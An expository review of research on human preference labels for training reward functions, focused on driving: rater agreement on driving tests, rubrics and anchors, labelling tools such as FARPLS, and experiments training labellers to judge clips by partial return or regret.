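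Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested agreement more directly. They selected pairs that several people had judged from a large set of choices between two summaries of the same post. They used these to make four training sets of 2,000 pairs each: one with the highest agreement, one with the lowest, one with a balanced range, and one sampled at random. They then trained a reward model on each set.

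The model trained on the balanced range predicted new choices most accurately, and the one trained on the lowest-agreement range was clearly the worst. Gooding and Mansoor also used Kendall's rank correlation to compare the models' rewards with experts' ratings of other summaries.

| Training pairs | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
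| Balanced range | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random sample | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |

The model learned to recognise factual errors from the pairs with high agreement, but it learned less about coherence and relevance, which are harder to judge. A reward function trained only on driving pairs that everyone agrees on may likewise learn that crashing is bad without learning how much room to leave a cyclist. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* kept only the "much better" pairs because people repeated those answers more often, but this kind of filtering risks removing the pairs that show subtler differences. Collecting several votes on each close pair would reduce the noise without discarding those pairs.

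These results don't show whether careful labelling helps. Gooding and Mansoor sorted pairs by agreement, and people agree more on pairs with an obvious winner, so the training sets differed in difficulty as well as label quality. In one of their examples, 22 people split 11 to 11 between two similar summaries, so any label for that pair is close to arbitrary, however carefully they read.

A cleaner test keeps the items the same and changes only how consistent the labels are. Wang and colleagues came close to this with their robot videos. Their smaller model, trained on the original labels, reached 77.1 out of 100 on human-annotated tests, and its own scores and choices agreed 64.8% of the time. After they corrected the scores in the labels, agreement rose to 71.9%, but the test result rose only to 78.0. Even that small gain may not come from the labels alone, because the second model learned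 from the corrected scores in an extra stage of reinforcement learning that the first didn't have. Without that stage, the model trained on the remaining data reached 76.6, slightly below the one trained on the original, contradictory labels.

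## Written criteria and agreement between raters

Driving examiners score real drives on written forms, so their tests show how closely people can agree about driving when they share criteria. Most studies of these tests report agreement only with the form in use. A few comparisons provide evidence of what written criteria add, but the most direct ones involve written text and a robot arm rather than driving.

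### The same candidate, tested twice

In the British practical driving test, the examiner looks for faults in 48 categories and grades each as a driving fault, a serious fault or a dangerous fault. The UK government's *Guide to assessment and marking* defines these grades. For example, a driving fault falls short of the standard of a safe and competent driver, and a serious fault is potentially dangerous.

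Baughan and Simpson (1999), in *Consistency of driving performance at the time of the L-test*, gave early findings from a study that tested learners twice at 20 test centres. Baughan and Sexton (2001) reported fuller results from 366 volunteers in *Driving Tests*. The volunteers took a second test within a few days of the first, and neither they nor the second examiner knew the first result. A single serious or dangerous fault meant failure.

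| | Passed second test | Failed second test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed first test | 80 | 57 |
| Failed first test | 75 | 154 |

Only 64% of candidates got the same result twice. Because most tests ended in failure, two unrelated results would match 52% of the time, so Cohen's kappa is just 0.25.

Disagreement between examiners probably explains little of this. According to Baughan and Sexton, two examiners in the same car agree very highly on the outcome, though they give no figure and don't say whether the two mark independently. They attribute much of the inconsistency to the candidates, many of whom take the test when they can only just pass on a good day. Their simplified model shows how much difference that makes. It gives a candidate's chance of passing as

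$$p=e^{-\lambda}$$

where λ is the candidate's average number of serious or dangerous faults per test. The chance of getting the same result twice then follows from p, as it did for repeated choices. A candidate who averages one such fault passes 37% of the time and gets the same result twice only 53% of the time, even if the examiner never makes a mistake. The figure is 83% for a candidate who averages 0.1 faults and 96% for one who averages four.

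A recorded drive stays the same however often people watch it, so this kind of variation can't make labellers disagree about a clip. The variation matters when someone judges a driver or a driving program from a single clip. A program that averages one serious fault every ten drives will show no serious fault in about 90% of them.

### Two raters, one drive

P-Drive is an on-road test for people whose age or health may affect their driving. An occupational therapist sits in the back seat and afterwards scores about 25 aspects of the drive from 1 to 4. In *Reliability of P-drive in occupational therapy following a short training session* (Vaucher, Di Biase and colleagues, 2015), two therapists with half a day of training scored 24 drivers aged 70 or over. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.95, which means that roughly 95% of the variation in scores came from real differences between drivers.

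*Standardized on-road tests assessing fitness-to-drive in people with cognitive impairments* (Bellagamba, Vionnet and colleagues, 2020) reviews P-Drive and 11 similar tests. For P-Drive, it also lists a kappa of only 0.45 when raters sort drivers into "pass" and "marginal or fail", but doesn't name the study behind that figure. Both figures could be right. P-Drive treats a total above 85 as fit to drive and a total from 81 to 85 as doubtful, so two raters who give 84 and 86 nearly agree on the score but disagree on the result. Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when almost everyone passes. If each rater passes 90% of drivers and they agree on nine drivers out of ten, kappa is 0.44.

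Rare faults cause a similar problem. In another test in the review, the ICC was 0.95 for all errors in handling traffic but −0.02 for errors with the pedals, which few drivers made. When hardly any drivers make an error, most of the variation in the scores comes from the raters. A driving rubric could likewise show poor agreement on collisions only because the dataset contains so few.

In one study from the review, two assessors scored 27 stroke patients, one riding in the car and the other watching a video of the same drive. The ICC for their overall ratings was 0.62, compared with 0.80 between the video assessor and an outside assessor who also watched the videos. The two figures come from different pairs of assessors, so the video may not explain the whole gap, but people labelling clips may agree with one another partly because they all miss what a passenger would notice.

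Only one of the reviewed tests allows a fairly direct comparison of an itemised form with an overall impression. In the Washington University Road Test, instructors assessed 63 drivers twice, a month apart. Their itemised scores had a stability of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for their global ratings. Both figures come from the same pairs of drives, so changes in the driving can't easily explain the difference. However, a total over many items may simply have allowed finer distinctions than the global rating, and it is unclear from the review which statistic the figures represent.

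Raters can agree closely without a long form. In the Australian study *Validation of Brief Screening Tools to Identify Impaired Driving Among Older Adults*, therapists rated each driver's safety from 1 to 10, with 1 to 3 meaning serious errors and a low chance of passing a driving test. The ICC between raters was 0.94. *Prediction of Driving Safety in Individuals with Homonymous Hemianopia and Quadrantanopia* included drivers who had lost part of their field of vision. A specialist in the front seat knew each driver's medical history and two raters in the back did not, but all three agreed on who had passed.

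These results probably overstate how well labellers would agree about ordinary clips. The drivers ranged from safe to dangerous, which raises an ICC, and the raters watched each driver for much longer than a few seconds. Bellagamba and colleagues also rated most of the evidence on the 12 tests as very low quality and none of it as high, mainly because the samples were small.

### Criteria, weights and anchors

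Without shared criteria, one labeller may watch the gaps between cars while another watches the speed. A written list of criteria makes both look at the same things, but they can still disagree about which drive is better. Suppose they agree that drive A passes a cyclist too closely and that drive B waits too long at a junction. If one cares more about the cyclist and the other about the delay, they will choose different drives.

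Fixed weights remove this disagreement from the scores. Waymo's rubric deducts 2 points for the close pass and 1 for the hesitation, so both labellers must score B higher, even if they still disagree about which drive is better. Their agreement isn't evidence that the weights are right, because the person who wrote the rubric chose the weights for them.

A behaviour-anchored scale ties its numbers to descriptions of observable behaviour, called anchors, which can make a "3" mean the same thing to different people. In one of the tests that Bellagamba and colleagues reviewed, the ICC between raters was 0.88 when they marked each manoeuvre as right or wrong, and 0.94 when they graded the severity of the error on a four-point scale. But written descriptions don't guarantee that people will use a scale the same way, as the painting experts showed.

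Anchors are hard to write. *Cultural Translation and Adaptation of the Performance Analysis of Driving Ability (P‐Drive)* (Ziswiler, Patomella and Margot-Cattin, 2026) reports this difficulty in adapting P-Drive for German-speaking Switzerland. P-Drive has four levels (competent, hesitant, ineffective and incompetent), and a manual gives examples for each item. Six experts tried the translated form on a 30-minute video of a drive. They couldn't tell "minor help", "verbal prompting" and "need help" apart for reversing. Five of the six had no training in P-Drive, which may explain some of the confusion.

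The experts also disputed the anchor for speeding. The English version gave a 3 for driving 5 to 10 km/h over the limit, which none of them found acceptable, especially in a 30 km/h zone. They couldn't agree on a replacement. Some wanted a percentage, and others would have allowed no speeding. The adapted version gives a 2 for exceeding the limit by 10% or more over an extended period.

This change can move a score by two levels. A driver who holds 34 km/h in a 30 zone is less than 5 km/h over the limit, which would presumably have earned a 4 under the old anchor but gets a 2 under the new one. On a road with a limit of 120, a driver at 130 would have got a 3 before but now stays below the 10% threshold. Raters could apply either version consistently. Ziswiler and colleagues note that the stricter item needs to be tested again, because its scores may no longer be comparable with those from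 other versions of P-Drive.

### Five aspects before an overall choice

In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) tested shared criteria on 200 pairs of texts written by a language model, randomly dividing the pairs into two groups. For one group, three annotators chose the better text. For the other, annotators first judged five aspects (following the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic) and then made an overall choice. No formula linked the aspects to that choice, so the annotators had to weigh them for themselves.

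Annotators agreed more about the separate aspects than the first group did about which text was better. Judging the aspects first also raised agreement on the overall choice, by about 5 percentage points according to Quan. Quan says the annotators worked only about 10% more slowly, because they spent most of their time reading the texts.

The experiment is too small to establish a gain that small. If each group had 100 pairs and agreement rose from 70% to 75%, the standard error of the difference would be roughly as large as the gain, so chance alone could produce it. The extra questions may also have helped by making people read more carefully. To separate the two effects, a control group could spend the same extra time on the texts without any list of aspects.

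If the gain is real, it is probably worth the extra time. Under the model used earlier for repeated choices, a rise in agreement from 70% to 75% means each choice matches the shared true favourite 85% of the time instead of 82%, and so carries about 0.40 bits of information instead of 0.31. After allowing for the slower pace, annotators would supply about 15% more information per hour. The extra time might be a larger share of the total for driving clips, because watching a five-second clip takes less time than reading two texts.

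### Pointing out what labellers miss

FARPLS, a tool for labelling videos of a robot arm, helps labellers notice differences between trajectories but gives them no scoring rule or weights. Lyu, Das and colleagues (*FARPLS*, 2024) designed it after watching 12 people compare 36 pairs of videos in which the arm moved a can from one table to another.

Many of the 12 participants had trouble forming criteria because they didn't yet know what the robot might do. One began by treating a knocked-over can as a serious failure, then changed his mind after seeing the robot knock a can down and still pick it up, so his early and late choices followed different standards. Others couldn't tell whether a path was unusually long without knowing the normal range. Participants also overlooked details, such as a light collision between the can and the table. Some got bored, and one called the work "incredibly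 tedious".

FARPLS responds to these problems in several ways:

- It groups similar trajectories and begins with pairs that differ clearly, so that labellers see the range of behaviour early.
- Buttons jump to important moments, such as a collision, the can's highest point or its release.
- A chart shows the feature on which each trajectory is most unusual, compared with the rest of the dataset.
- After roughly every ten pairs, it repeats an earlier pair. It praises a labeller who gives the same answer and suggests a break to one who doesn't.

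In the main test, 21 people used FARPLS and 21 used an ordinary side-by-side display. Each judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeats. The FARPLS group gave the same answer to 89% of the repeats, compared with 79% for the other group (p = 0.005). FARPLS users also took 39% longer (1,877 seconds compared with 1,350) but didn't find the task more mentally demanding. The two groups were about equally confident in their labels, so confidence didn't reflect the difference in consistency.

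If we ignore ties and differences in difficulty between pairs, the same model implies that people who repeat 79% of their answers pick their true favourite 88% of the time, and people who repeat 89% do so 94% of the time. Raising the repeat rate from 79% to 89% halves the wrong choices and gives each label about 44% more information. But each label also takes 39% longer, so the information per hour hardly changes. FARPLS would therefore be most useful when clips are scarcer than labellers' time, as with Waymo's rare road events.

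The test measured only whether each person's answers were consistent with their own earlier ones. FARPLS could improve that consistency while leaving people just as divided about whether a fast trajectory is better than a smooth one. We also can't tell which feature of the tool helped. Showing the clearest differences first may have made the early repeats easier, and the feedback after each repeat may have prompted people to try harder to remember their answers.

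A driving version of the tool could mark the hardest braking and the closest pass, and show how unusual each was. That would help with the Reasonable Crowd videos, where viewers couldn't always see whether the car had hit something. But labellers might give too much weight to whatever the tool highlights, and a feature can be statistically unusual without being important.

### What the form leaves out

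A rubric can raise agreement between raters by making them all ignore the same thing. P-Drive may be an example. The two therapists agreed almost perfectly, but their scores explained only 44.5% of the variation in driving instructors' own judgements of the drivers. The instructors may have noticed something that the form doesn't cover, or they may have been inconsistent. Inconsistency alone could explain the gap if their judgements had a reliability of about 0.47 (0.445 divided by 0.95), which isn't far below the 0.53 for global ratings in the Washington test. The sample of 24 drivers is too small to show which explanation is right.

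P-Drive's score deliberately leaves out the general operation of the car, such as using the wipers and hazard lights. The Swiss experts wanted the test to cover this and the developer thought it useful, but it didn't fit the theory behind the other items, so it went into the notes. Most of the tests that Bellagamba and colleagues reviewed, including P-Drive, also leave out strategic decisions about when and where to drive.

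Baughan and Sexton's accident data show why that can matter. They matched the test records of 29,559 new drivers with the accidents those drivers reported in their first six months, and fitted the model

$$\text{accidents}=\text{miles}^{b_1}\,e^{\,b_2/\text{age}\,+\,b_3\,\text{dark}\,+\,b_4\,\text{faults}}$$

where "dark" records whether someone drove at night and "faults" counts the minor faults in their test. The effect of faults was statistically significant, so among people of the same age who drove equally far and equally often at night, those with more faults tended to have more accidents. The form therefore measured something real about safety. Yet men with many faults didn't actually have more accidents than other men, because they drove less and avoided the dark. The examiner's form had no place for that choice. An autonomous car makes similar choices when it takes an easier route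 or refuses to drive in fog, and labellers can't judge them from a five-second trajectory.

Whether an incomplete rubric is worth using depends partly on how many people judge each clip. Suppose a rubric's criteria account for 70% of the variance in the true quality of drives, and something it omits accounts for the other 30%. Labellers who give an overall impression consider everything, but their errors have as much variance as true quality does. Labellers who use the rubric have a tenth of that error variance. The ratings of two rubric users would then have a correlation of 0.88, compared with 0.50 for two people giving overall impressions.

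| Labellers averaged per drive | Correlation with true quality, overall impressions | Correlation with true quality, rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

The rubric is better with one labeller per drive, even though it omits nearly a third of what matters, but overall impressions are better with three or more because averaging reduces random errors and can't restore what the rubric leaves out. These figures are invented and depend on labellers making independent mistakes. Under either method, averaging won't correct a mistake that all the labellers make, such as overlooking the same cyclist.

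Labellers can score each aspect and also give an overall judgement, which avoids having to choose between the two. A program then predicts the overall judgement from the aspect scores and compares it with the actual one. If different labellers deviate from the prediction in the same direction on the same clips, they probably share a criterion that the rubric lacks. Unrelated deviations are more likely to be noise or personal taste.

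The order of the questions matters because a rater who has just scored five aspects may add them up to reach an overall judgement, which would hide anything the five aspects leave out. Asking for the overall judgement first on a random share of the clips would reveal this effect.

Quan's reward model uses both kinds of label. It has a separate component for each aspect, trained on choices made by an AI system, and a small network that combines the components, trained on people's overall choices. For role-play conversations, its accuracy on new choices rose from 56% before the aspects were added to 68% at its peak. But the final stage also used human choices that the 56% version wasn't trained on, so the aspects may not explain the whole gain.

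Rubrics can also leave room for discretion. British examiners may treat a repeated driving fault as potentially dangerous, although a single one wouldn't fail the candidate, and Waymo's labellers may deduct extra points when faults combine. Discretion lets raters respond to things the rubric's author didn't foresee, but it brings back some of the disagreement that the rubric was meant to remove. Raters may also overuse even a small allowance. The Swiss experts wanted a "not assessable" column for items that a drive hadn't tested, and P-Drive's developer worried that raters would tick it too often. If labellers had to write down a reason for each discretionary deduction, the rubric's author could turn the most common reasons into new criteria.

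## Training labellers: experiments with a simulated delivery vehicle

Labellers can learn from written criteria what to look for in a drive, but not how to compare two clips that both end before the trip is finished. One car may have collected more reward so far, while the other is better placed to finish. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025, revised April 2026) tested whether people can learn to apply a fixed rule in such cases, and whether learning from their choices then produces a better reward function. Their experiments use a delivery vehicle on a small grid.

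### Two rules for judging an unfinished drive

The usual Bradley–Terry model compares clips by their return, which researchers call the partial return when a clip covers only part of a drive. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If every action has a predictable result, regret is

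$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\left[G+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right]$$

Here G is the clip's partial return, and V\* is the highest return the car could still collect from a given position. A clip in which every decision is optimal has a regret of 0. The probability formula stays the same, except that the clip with the lower regret is now more likely to be chosen.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin. The vehicle loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for collecting a coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal, which ends the drive. Suppose it starts five moves from the goal (the distances here are invented). In drive A, the vehicle makes three moves in the wrong direction and collects a coin, and there are no more coins on the way back. In drive B, it makes three moves towards the goal.

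| | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Moves still needed | 8 | 2 |
| Best return from there | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Best possible final score | 40 | 45 |
| Regret (45 minus the final score) | 5 | 0 |

Partial return gives a 73% chance that the labeller picks A. Regret gives a 99% chance of B.

The same thing can happen with real cars. Knox and colleagues describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and another of a car that escapes a crash with only a scrape. The first car has the higher partial return because it has lost no points. The second car ranks higher by regret, and most people would probably prefer it too.

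The two rules agree if both drives start in the same place, run to the end and involve no chance. The choice of rule therefore matters most for short clips, such as Waymo's five-second trajectories. It also matters when luck plays a part. If a car overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody, its partial return is good, but the general form of regret still penalises the overtaking because it compares each action with the best one available, regardless of what happened next.

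### The delivery task

The vehicle moves one square at a time. Each move subtracts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. A coin adds 1 point and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 points, hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the drive. Most clips last three moves.

Participants learned these values and drove the vehicle on practice maps before judging any clips. The researchers knew the true reward function, so they could calculate which clip each rule favoured. The program that learned from the choices didn't have this information.

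Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested each learned reward function by working out the best way to drive under it and measuring that driving with the true rewards. They rescaled the average return so that random driving scored 0 and the best possible driving scored 1, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. They divided each set of choices into smaller training sets and counted how many led to near-optimal driving.

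The experiments tested three ways of steering people towards a rule: showing them the relevant number on the screen, training them, and changing the question. The table gives the share of choices that matched each rule. The last column compares the rewards that a program assuming that rule learned from the steered and unsteered groups.

| Method | Rule | Choices matching the rule, unsteered group | Choices matching the rule, steered group | Learned reward |
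|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| Training, then a new task | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Changed question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
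| Changed question | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |

The verdicts in the last column come from comparing curves by eye, without a significance test.

In all four experiments, the unsteered groups' choices matched regret more closely than partial return. Knox and colleagues had also found in 2022 that regret predicted people's choices better in this task and led to better learned rewards. A designer could therefore use a regret model to learn the reward, without steering the labellers.

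A program that assumes regret has to re-estimate the best possible driving every time it adjusts the reward function, because V\* depends on that function. This is manageable on a grid but would be much harder in traffic. Partial return only requires adding up rewards, so it might be worth training people to follow it. Another option is contrastive preference learning, a regret-based method that learns how to act directly from the choices, without learning a reward function.

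### Putting the number on the screen

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each clip's partial return, 43 saw its regret (labelled "opportunity cost") and 42 saw only the clips. Each person judged 35 to 50 pairs. Although nobody told the first two groups to use the number, the share of choices that matched the rule rose by 27 percentage points for partial return and 20 for regret (p < 0.001 for both).

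This can't be done with real driving, because a program that could display the correct number would already have the reward function. But the experiment shows how readily people change their choices, and it supports the worry that labellers may give too much weight to whatever a tool such as FARPLS highlights.

### Practice with feedback

The training experiment had three groups of ten people. Each person judged 50 pairs of clips, and all three groups saw the same 500 pairs. The partial-return group learned to calculate the "score so far", and the regret group learned to calculate the "biggest possible final score". This final score ranks two clips in the same order as regret when both clips start in the same place, as they did here.

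Training went through these steps:

1. Participants drove the vehicle with the number displayed, then calculated its parts for sample drives and got feedback.
2. They judged six pairs without being told how.
3. They learned the rule from a worked example, then judged six more pairs with feedback.
4. They learned what not to do and judged a final six pairs with feedback. The partial-return group, for example, was told not to choose a path because it might score more later.

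Labellers received no feedback during the main task, but the trained groups' questions still included the rule they had been taught. These groups were asked which path had the highest "score so far" or "biggest possible final score", while the untrained group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measured the combined effect of the training and this reminder.

Both groups moved towards the rule they had been taught. The increase for partial return, from 53.7% to 75.5%, is large. The increase for regret, from 68.8% to 75.4%, is less certain. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0025 for it, but the percentages give about 0.02, and both calculations assume the choices were independent, though they came from only ten people per group. If individuals' rates of following the rule have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two groups of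 ten would have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points through chance alone. The 6.6-point increase for regret is about 1.5 times that, while the 21.8-point increase for partial return is nearly five times.

Exclusions also make the groups harder to compare. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues removed and replaced anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended with the vehicle hitting a sheep. They removed 9 of 19 people from each of the untrained and partial-return groups, but only 1 of 11 from the regret group. Learning to calculate regret may have helped people understand the task, but the remaining groups were no longer purely random samples.

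Regret predicted the choices of the partial-return group worse than those of the untrained group, so these labellers had moved away from the regret rule and towards the partial-return rule. If training had only taught people the point values better, trained labellers should have followed both rules more closely.

Practice results would not have helped select labellers here. Everyone in the partial-return group matched the rule equally often on the last six practice pairs. In the regret group, people who did better on those pairs did not follow the rule more closely afterwards (correlation −0.14, p = 0.71), though ten people are too few to rule out a link.

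### Better labels, worse reward

The regret group's choices produced near-optimal driving more often than the untrained group's, but the partial-return group's choices did not. The rewards learned from the partial-return group's choices were comparatively poor, even though those choices followed the partial-return rule much more closely than the untrained group's did and the program assumed the same rule. According to the conclusion, all the training improved the learned reward, but the paper's summary table marks the partial-return result as a change for the worse.

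The appendix attributes the failure to the choice of clips. Adding a constant to every move's reward doesn't affect comparisons between clips of equal length. Suppose the program learns a reward function that is 2 points too high per move, so that ordinary road is worth +1 instead of −1. If every clip lasts three moves, this function fits the labels exactly as well as the right one.

With 1 point for every move, the vehicle would score higher by driving around forever than by reaching the goal. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues discounted rewards by a factor of 0.999 per move, so endless driving would be worth about 1/(1 − 0.999) = 1,000 points, compared with around 50 for arriving. Better labels can't fix this if all the clips have the same length.

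A clip that ends early can expose the error. If one clip reaches the goal in two moves and the other lasts three, the extra points add 4 to the first and 6 to the second, so the right and wrong reward functions predict different probabilities. The researchers had deliberately included many such pairs in the on-screen experiment. For the training experiment, they mostly generated clips from random moves, to be more realistic. In 72 of the 500 pairs, one clip ended early, but the researchers argue in the appendix that the data still lacked some of the kinds of pairs that partial return requires.

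Regret doesn't have this problem, because V\* changes too. If every move earned a point, the best plan would be to keep driving, and moving towards the goal would be no better than moving away from it. The labellers' preference for approaching the goal would contradict that reward function.

To test the explanation, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues added 50 pairs in which one clip reached the goal early and the other didn't finish. A program labelled these pairs using the true reward function. Adding them made learning under partial return lead to near-optimal driving more often, for every group and every size of training set. The same pairs made little difference to learning under regret, which suggests that the kind of clip mattered more than the accuracy of the labels, although some of the improvement could have come from the new labels having no mistakes.

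Oddly, the program that assumed partial return learned good rewards from the people trained on regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) offers a possible reason. If people choose by regret but the program assumes partial return, the "reward" it learns for each action actually measures how much worse that action is than the best one. The best action gets 0 and every other action gets less, so a vehicle that maximises this number still drives well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues haven't tested whether this explains their result.

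Driving datasets usually pair clips of equal length, so they could leave the same constant undetermined. A car trained on such a reward might avoid arriving if the constant is wrong in one direction, or crash quickly rather than make a long trip if it is wrong in the other. Including some pairs in which one drive finishes or crashes early would guard against both errors and take much less effort than retraining the labellers.

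### Labelling a different task

Training is practical only if people can learn a rule on a simple task and apply it to another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained new groups of ten on the delivery task, then had them judge a spaceship flying to Earth across a grid. The point values were different, with each ordinary move subtracting 5 points, an asteroid field subtracting 15 and a gold nugget adding 3.

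People trained on partial return matched that rule in 86.3% of their choices, compared with 60.0% for the untrained group (p < 0.01 on the paired test of how well the rule predicted their choices). Training on regret had no measurable effect, with 72.6% of choices matching the rule in the trained group and 72.9% in the untrained group.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because the regret group had to learn a harder calculation and then a new task. After the experiment, participants answered three questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

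| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of staying focused (7 = very difficult) | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Own ability to work out the number (7 = very good) | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Agreement with the rule (7 = always agreed) | 4.8 | 6.6 |

All three differences were significant at the 0.05 level. In the earlier training experiment, the two groups hadn't differed significantly in focus or ability, which fits the explanation. But 2.4 is near the easy end of the scale, so the answers are better evidence of a hard calculation than of exhaustion. The untrained group also followed regret in most of its choices, which left less room for improvement. Giving people a day's rest between the training and the new task would help separate these explanations.

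Training also roughly doubled the time participants needed. At $15 an hour, their payments of $3.75 and $7.50 imply about 15 minutes without training and 30 with it. The extra 15 minutes adds a lot to the work of someone who judges only 50 pairs, but little to that of someone who judges thousands. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition instead of arithmetic, which might be quicker and less tiring.

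In the new task, the learned reward improved for both rules, although the regret labels were no closer to their rule than before. In the original task, the partial-return labels moved much closer to their rule, but the reward got worse. So the change in the labels didn't predict the change in the reward in two of the four training comparisons. The share of choices that match a rule omits details such as which pairs people got wrong and whether their mistakes favoured the same behaviour.

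### Changing only the question

Rewording the question is much cheaper than training. In this experiment, nine people in each group answered one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?" (no steering)
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (partial return)
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (regret)

The question about outcomes raised the share of choices matching partial return from 54.8% to 65.2% (p = 0.016), about half the increase from training. The question about decision-making had no significant effect on this share (p = 0.71). Both questions improved the learned rewards, but with nine people per group, the improvement could partly reflect who happened to be in each group. The researchers had to exclude 33 of the 60 people they recruited and paid.

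In a follow-up experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit. A good decision could now have a bad result, so judging a clip by regret was no longer the same as judging it by how much it had improved the vehicle's prospects. To encourage people to judge by improvement, the researchers wrote a new question, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" It did not significantly move people towards that rule, and by one of the paper's two measures it moved them significantly towards regret. The question about decision-making had no significant effect on either measure.

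Wording can therefore change the labels in unexpected ways. The Reasonable Crowd's labellers had to pick the "more reasonable" drive, which may have led them to focus more on the driver's decisions than on the outcome. A pilot test of several wordings, using clips where the two rules favour different choices, would show which rule people were following before a reward was fitted.

### What labellers think the car can do

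Regret is calculated as if the car will make the best possible decisions after the clip ends, but people may not expect it to. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff edge and a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an imperfect driver trained on a labeller's preference for that road may go over the edge.

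Their model replaces the best possible driver in the regret formula with the driver the labeller imagines. They argue that labellers should ideally imagine the driver that training will produce, which may be far from perfect.

The test used a grid with a goal worth 200 points and two cliff squares worth −200. Simulated labellers judged random trajectories, and a program learned from their choices. The program then took a random action some of the time, as an unreliable driver might.

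| Chance of a random action | Average return if labellers knew the chance | Average return if labellers assumed perfect control |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| 30% | −3.7 | −4.1 |
| 50% | −7.4 | −8.5 |

Accurate beliefs helped only slightly when the driver was unreliable, and did harm when the driver made few mistakes. The simulation is better evidence that beliefs can matter than that correcting them always helps.

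Dandekar and colleagues then ran a study with people, using videos from the driving simulator CARLA. One group watched a car obey the law and overtake safely, another watched a car drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of legal drives along the same route. In each pair, one car drove faster but left less room for error, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle, and the other drove more cautiously.

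People who saw the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who saw the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31). Ignoring ties, a random person who saw the crash gave more cautious answers than a random person who saw the safe car about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video, so we can't tell whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe drive made them bolder, or both.

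The sample was also heavily filtered. Of the 259 people recruited, 146 passed the quality checks, and the analysis used 46 from each group. It counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. If the videos affected which questions people felt sure about, the groups may differ partly because they were answering different questions. The researchers didn't train a driving system on these choices, so the effect on a learned reward is unknown.

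They recommend telling labellers about the car's known limitations, or showing them its latest driving between rounds of training. But seeing the car crash repeatedly early in training may make labellers favour more caution than the finished car needs. Their standards would then shift as the car improved, so early and late labels would reflect different beliefs. Recording what each labeller had seen before each session would at least let researchers check for this.

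### Whose judgement the labels express

Employers have long used a similar method, called frame-of-reference training, for people who rate job performance. Raters score practice examples and then compare their scores with those of experts, so that everyone learns the same standard. Someone has to decide on the correct scores first. In the delivery task, a program could calculate them from the point values, but for real driving they would have to come from experts or the system's designer.

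This raises the objection that training replaces the labeller's judgement with the designer's. If a company teaches its labellers that close passes are acceptable and they then label them that way, the company has learned nothing about what people want.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that their methods don't try to change what people value, only how people turn those values into choices. In the coin example, two labellers may agree on every point value and still choose different drives because one counts the points earned so far and the other thinks about the final score. Teaching them both the same rule removes that disagreement without telling either what a coin is worth. Even untrained choices reflect more than people's values. The paper cites earlier work in which people changed their answers when they believed a machine would learn from them.

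The reply is sound if labellers already have values that they can add up. In these experiments they did, because the researchers had taught them the points. Drivers don't have a number in mind for a close pass or a harsh stop. Someone would have to supply the numbers to teach them to calculate a "score so far" for a real drive, so the training would include the designer's values after all. Teaching regret by intuition is less open to this objection, because people can consider which driver made better decisions without a list of points.

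After the main training experiment, people trained on regret rated their agreement with the rule 6.3 out of 7 on average, while people trained on partial return rated theirs only 4.2. The second group often followed a rule that they didn't think identified the better path. Their choices can still be useful to a program built around the rule they followed, but anyone who later reads the dataset as a record of which drives people liked will misunderstand it.

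These experiments can't settle the dispute, because everyone learned the same point values before labelling. A better test would use values that differ from person to person. Labellers could first write down how they weigh speed, comfort and safety, as participants in the slider study did with their preferences for the drinks robot. Half would then train on one rule and half on the other. If the rewards learned from their choices still matched what each person had written, the training would have changed only how they expressed their values. If the rewards were more alike than the written values, the training would have replaced some of the labellers' judgement with the designer's.
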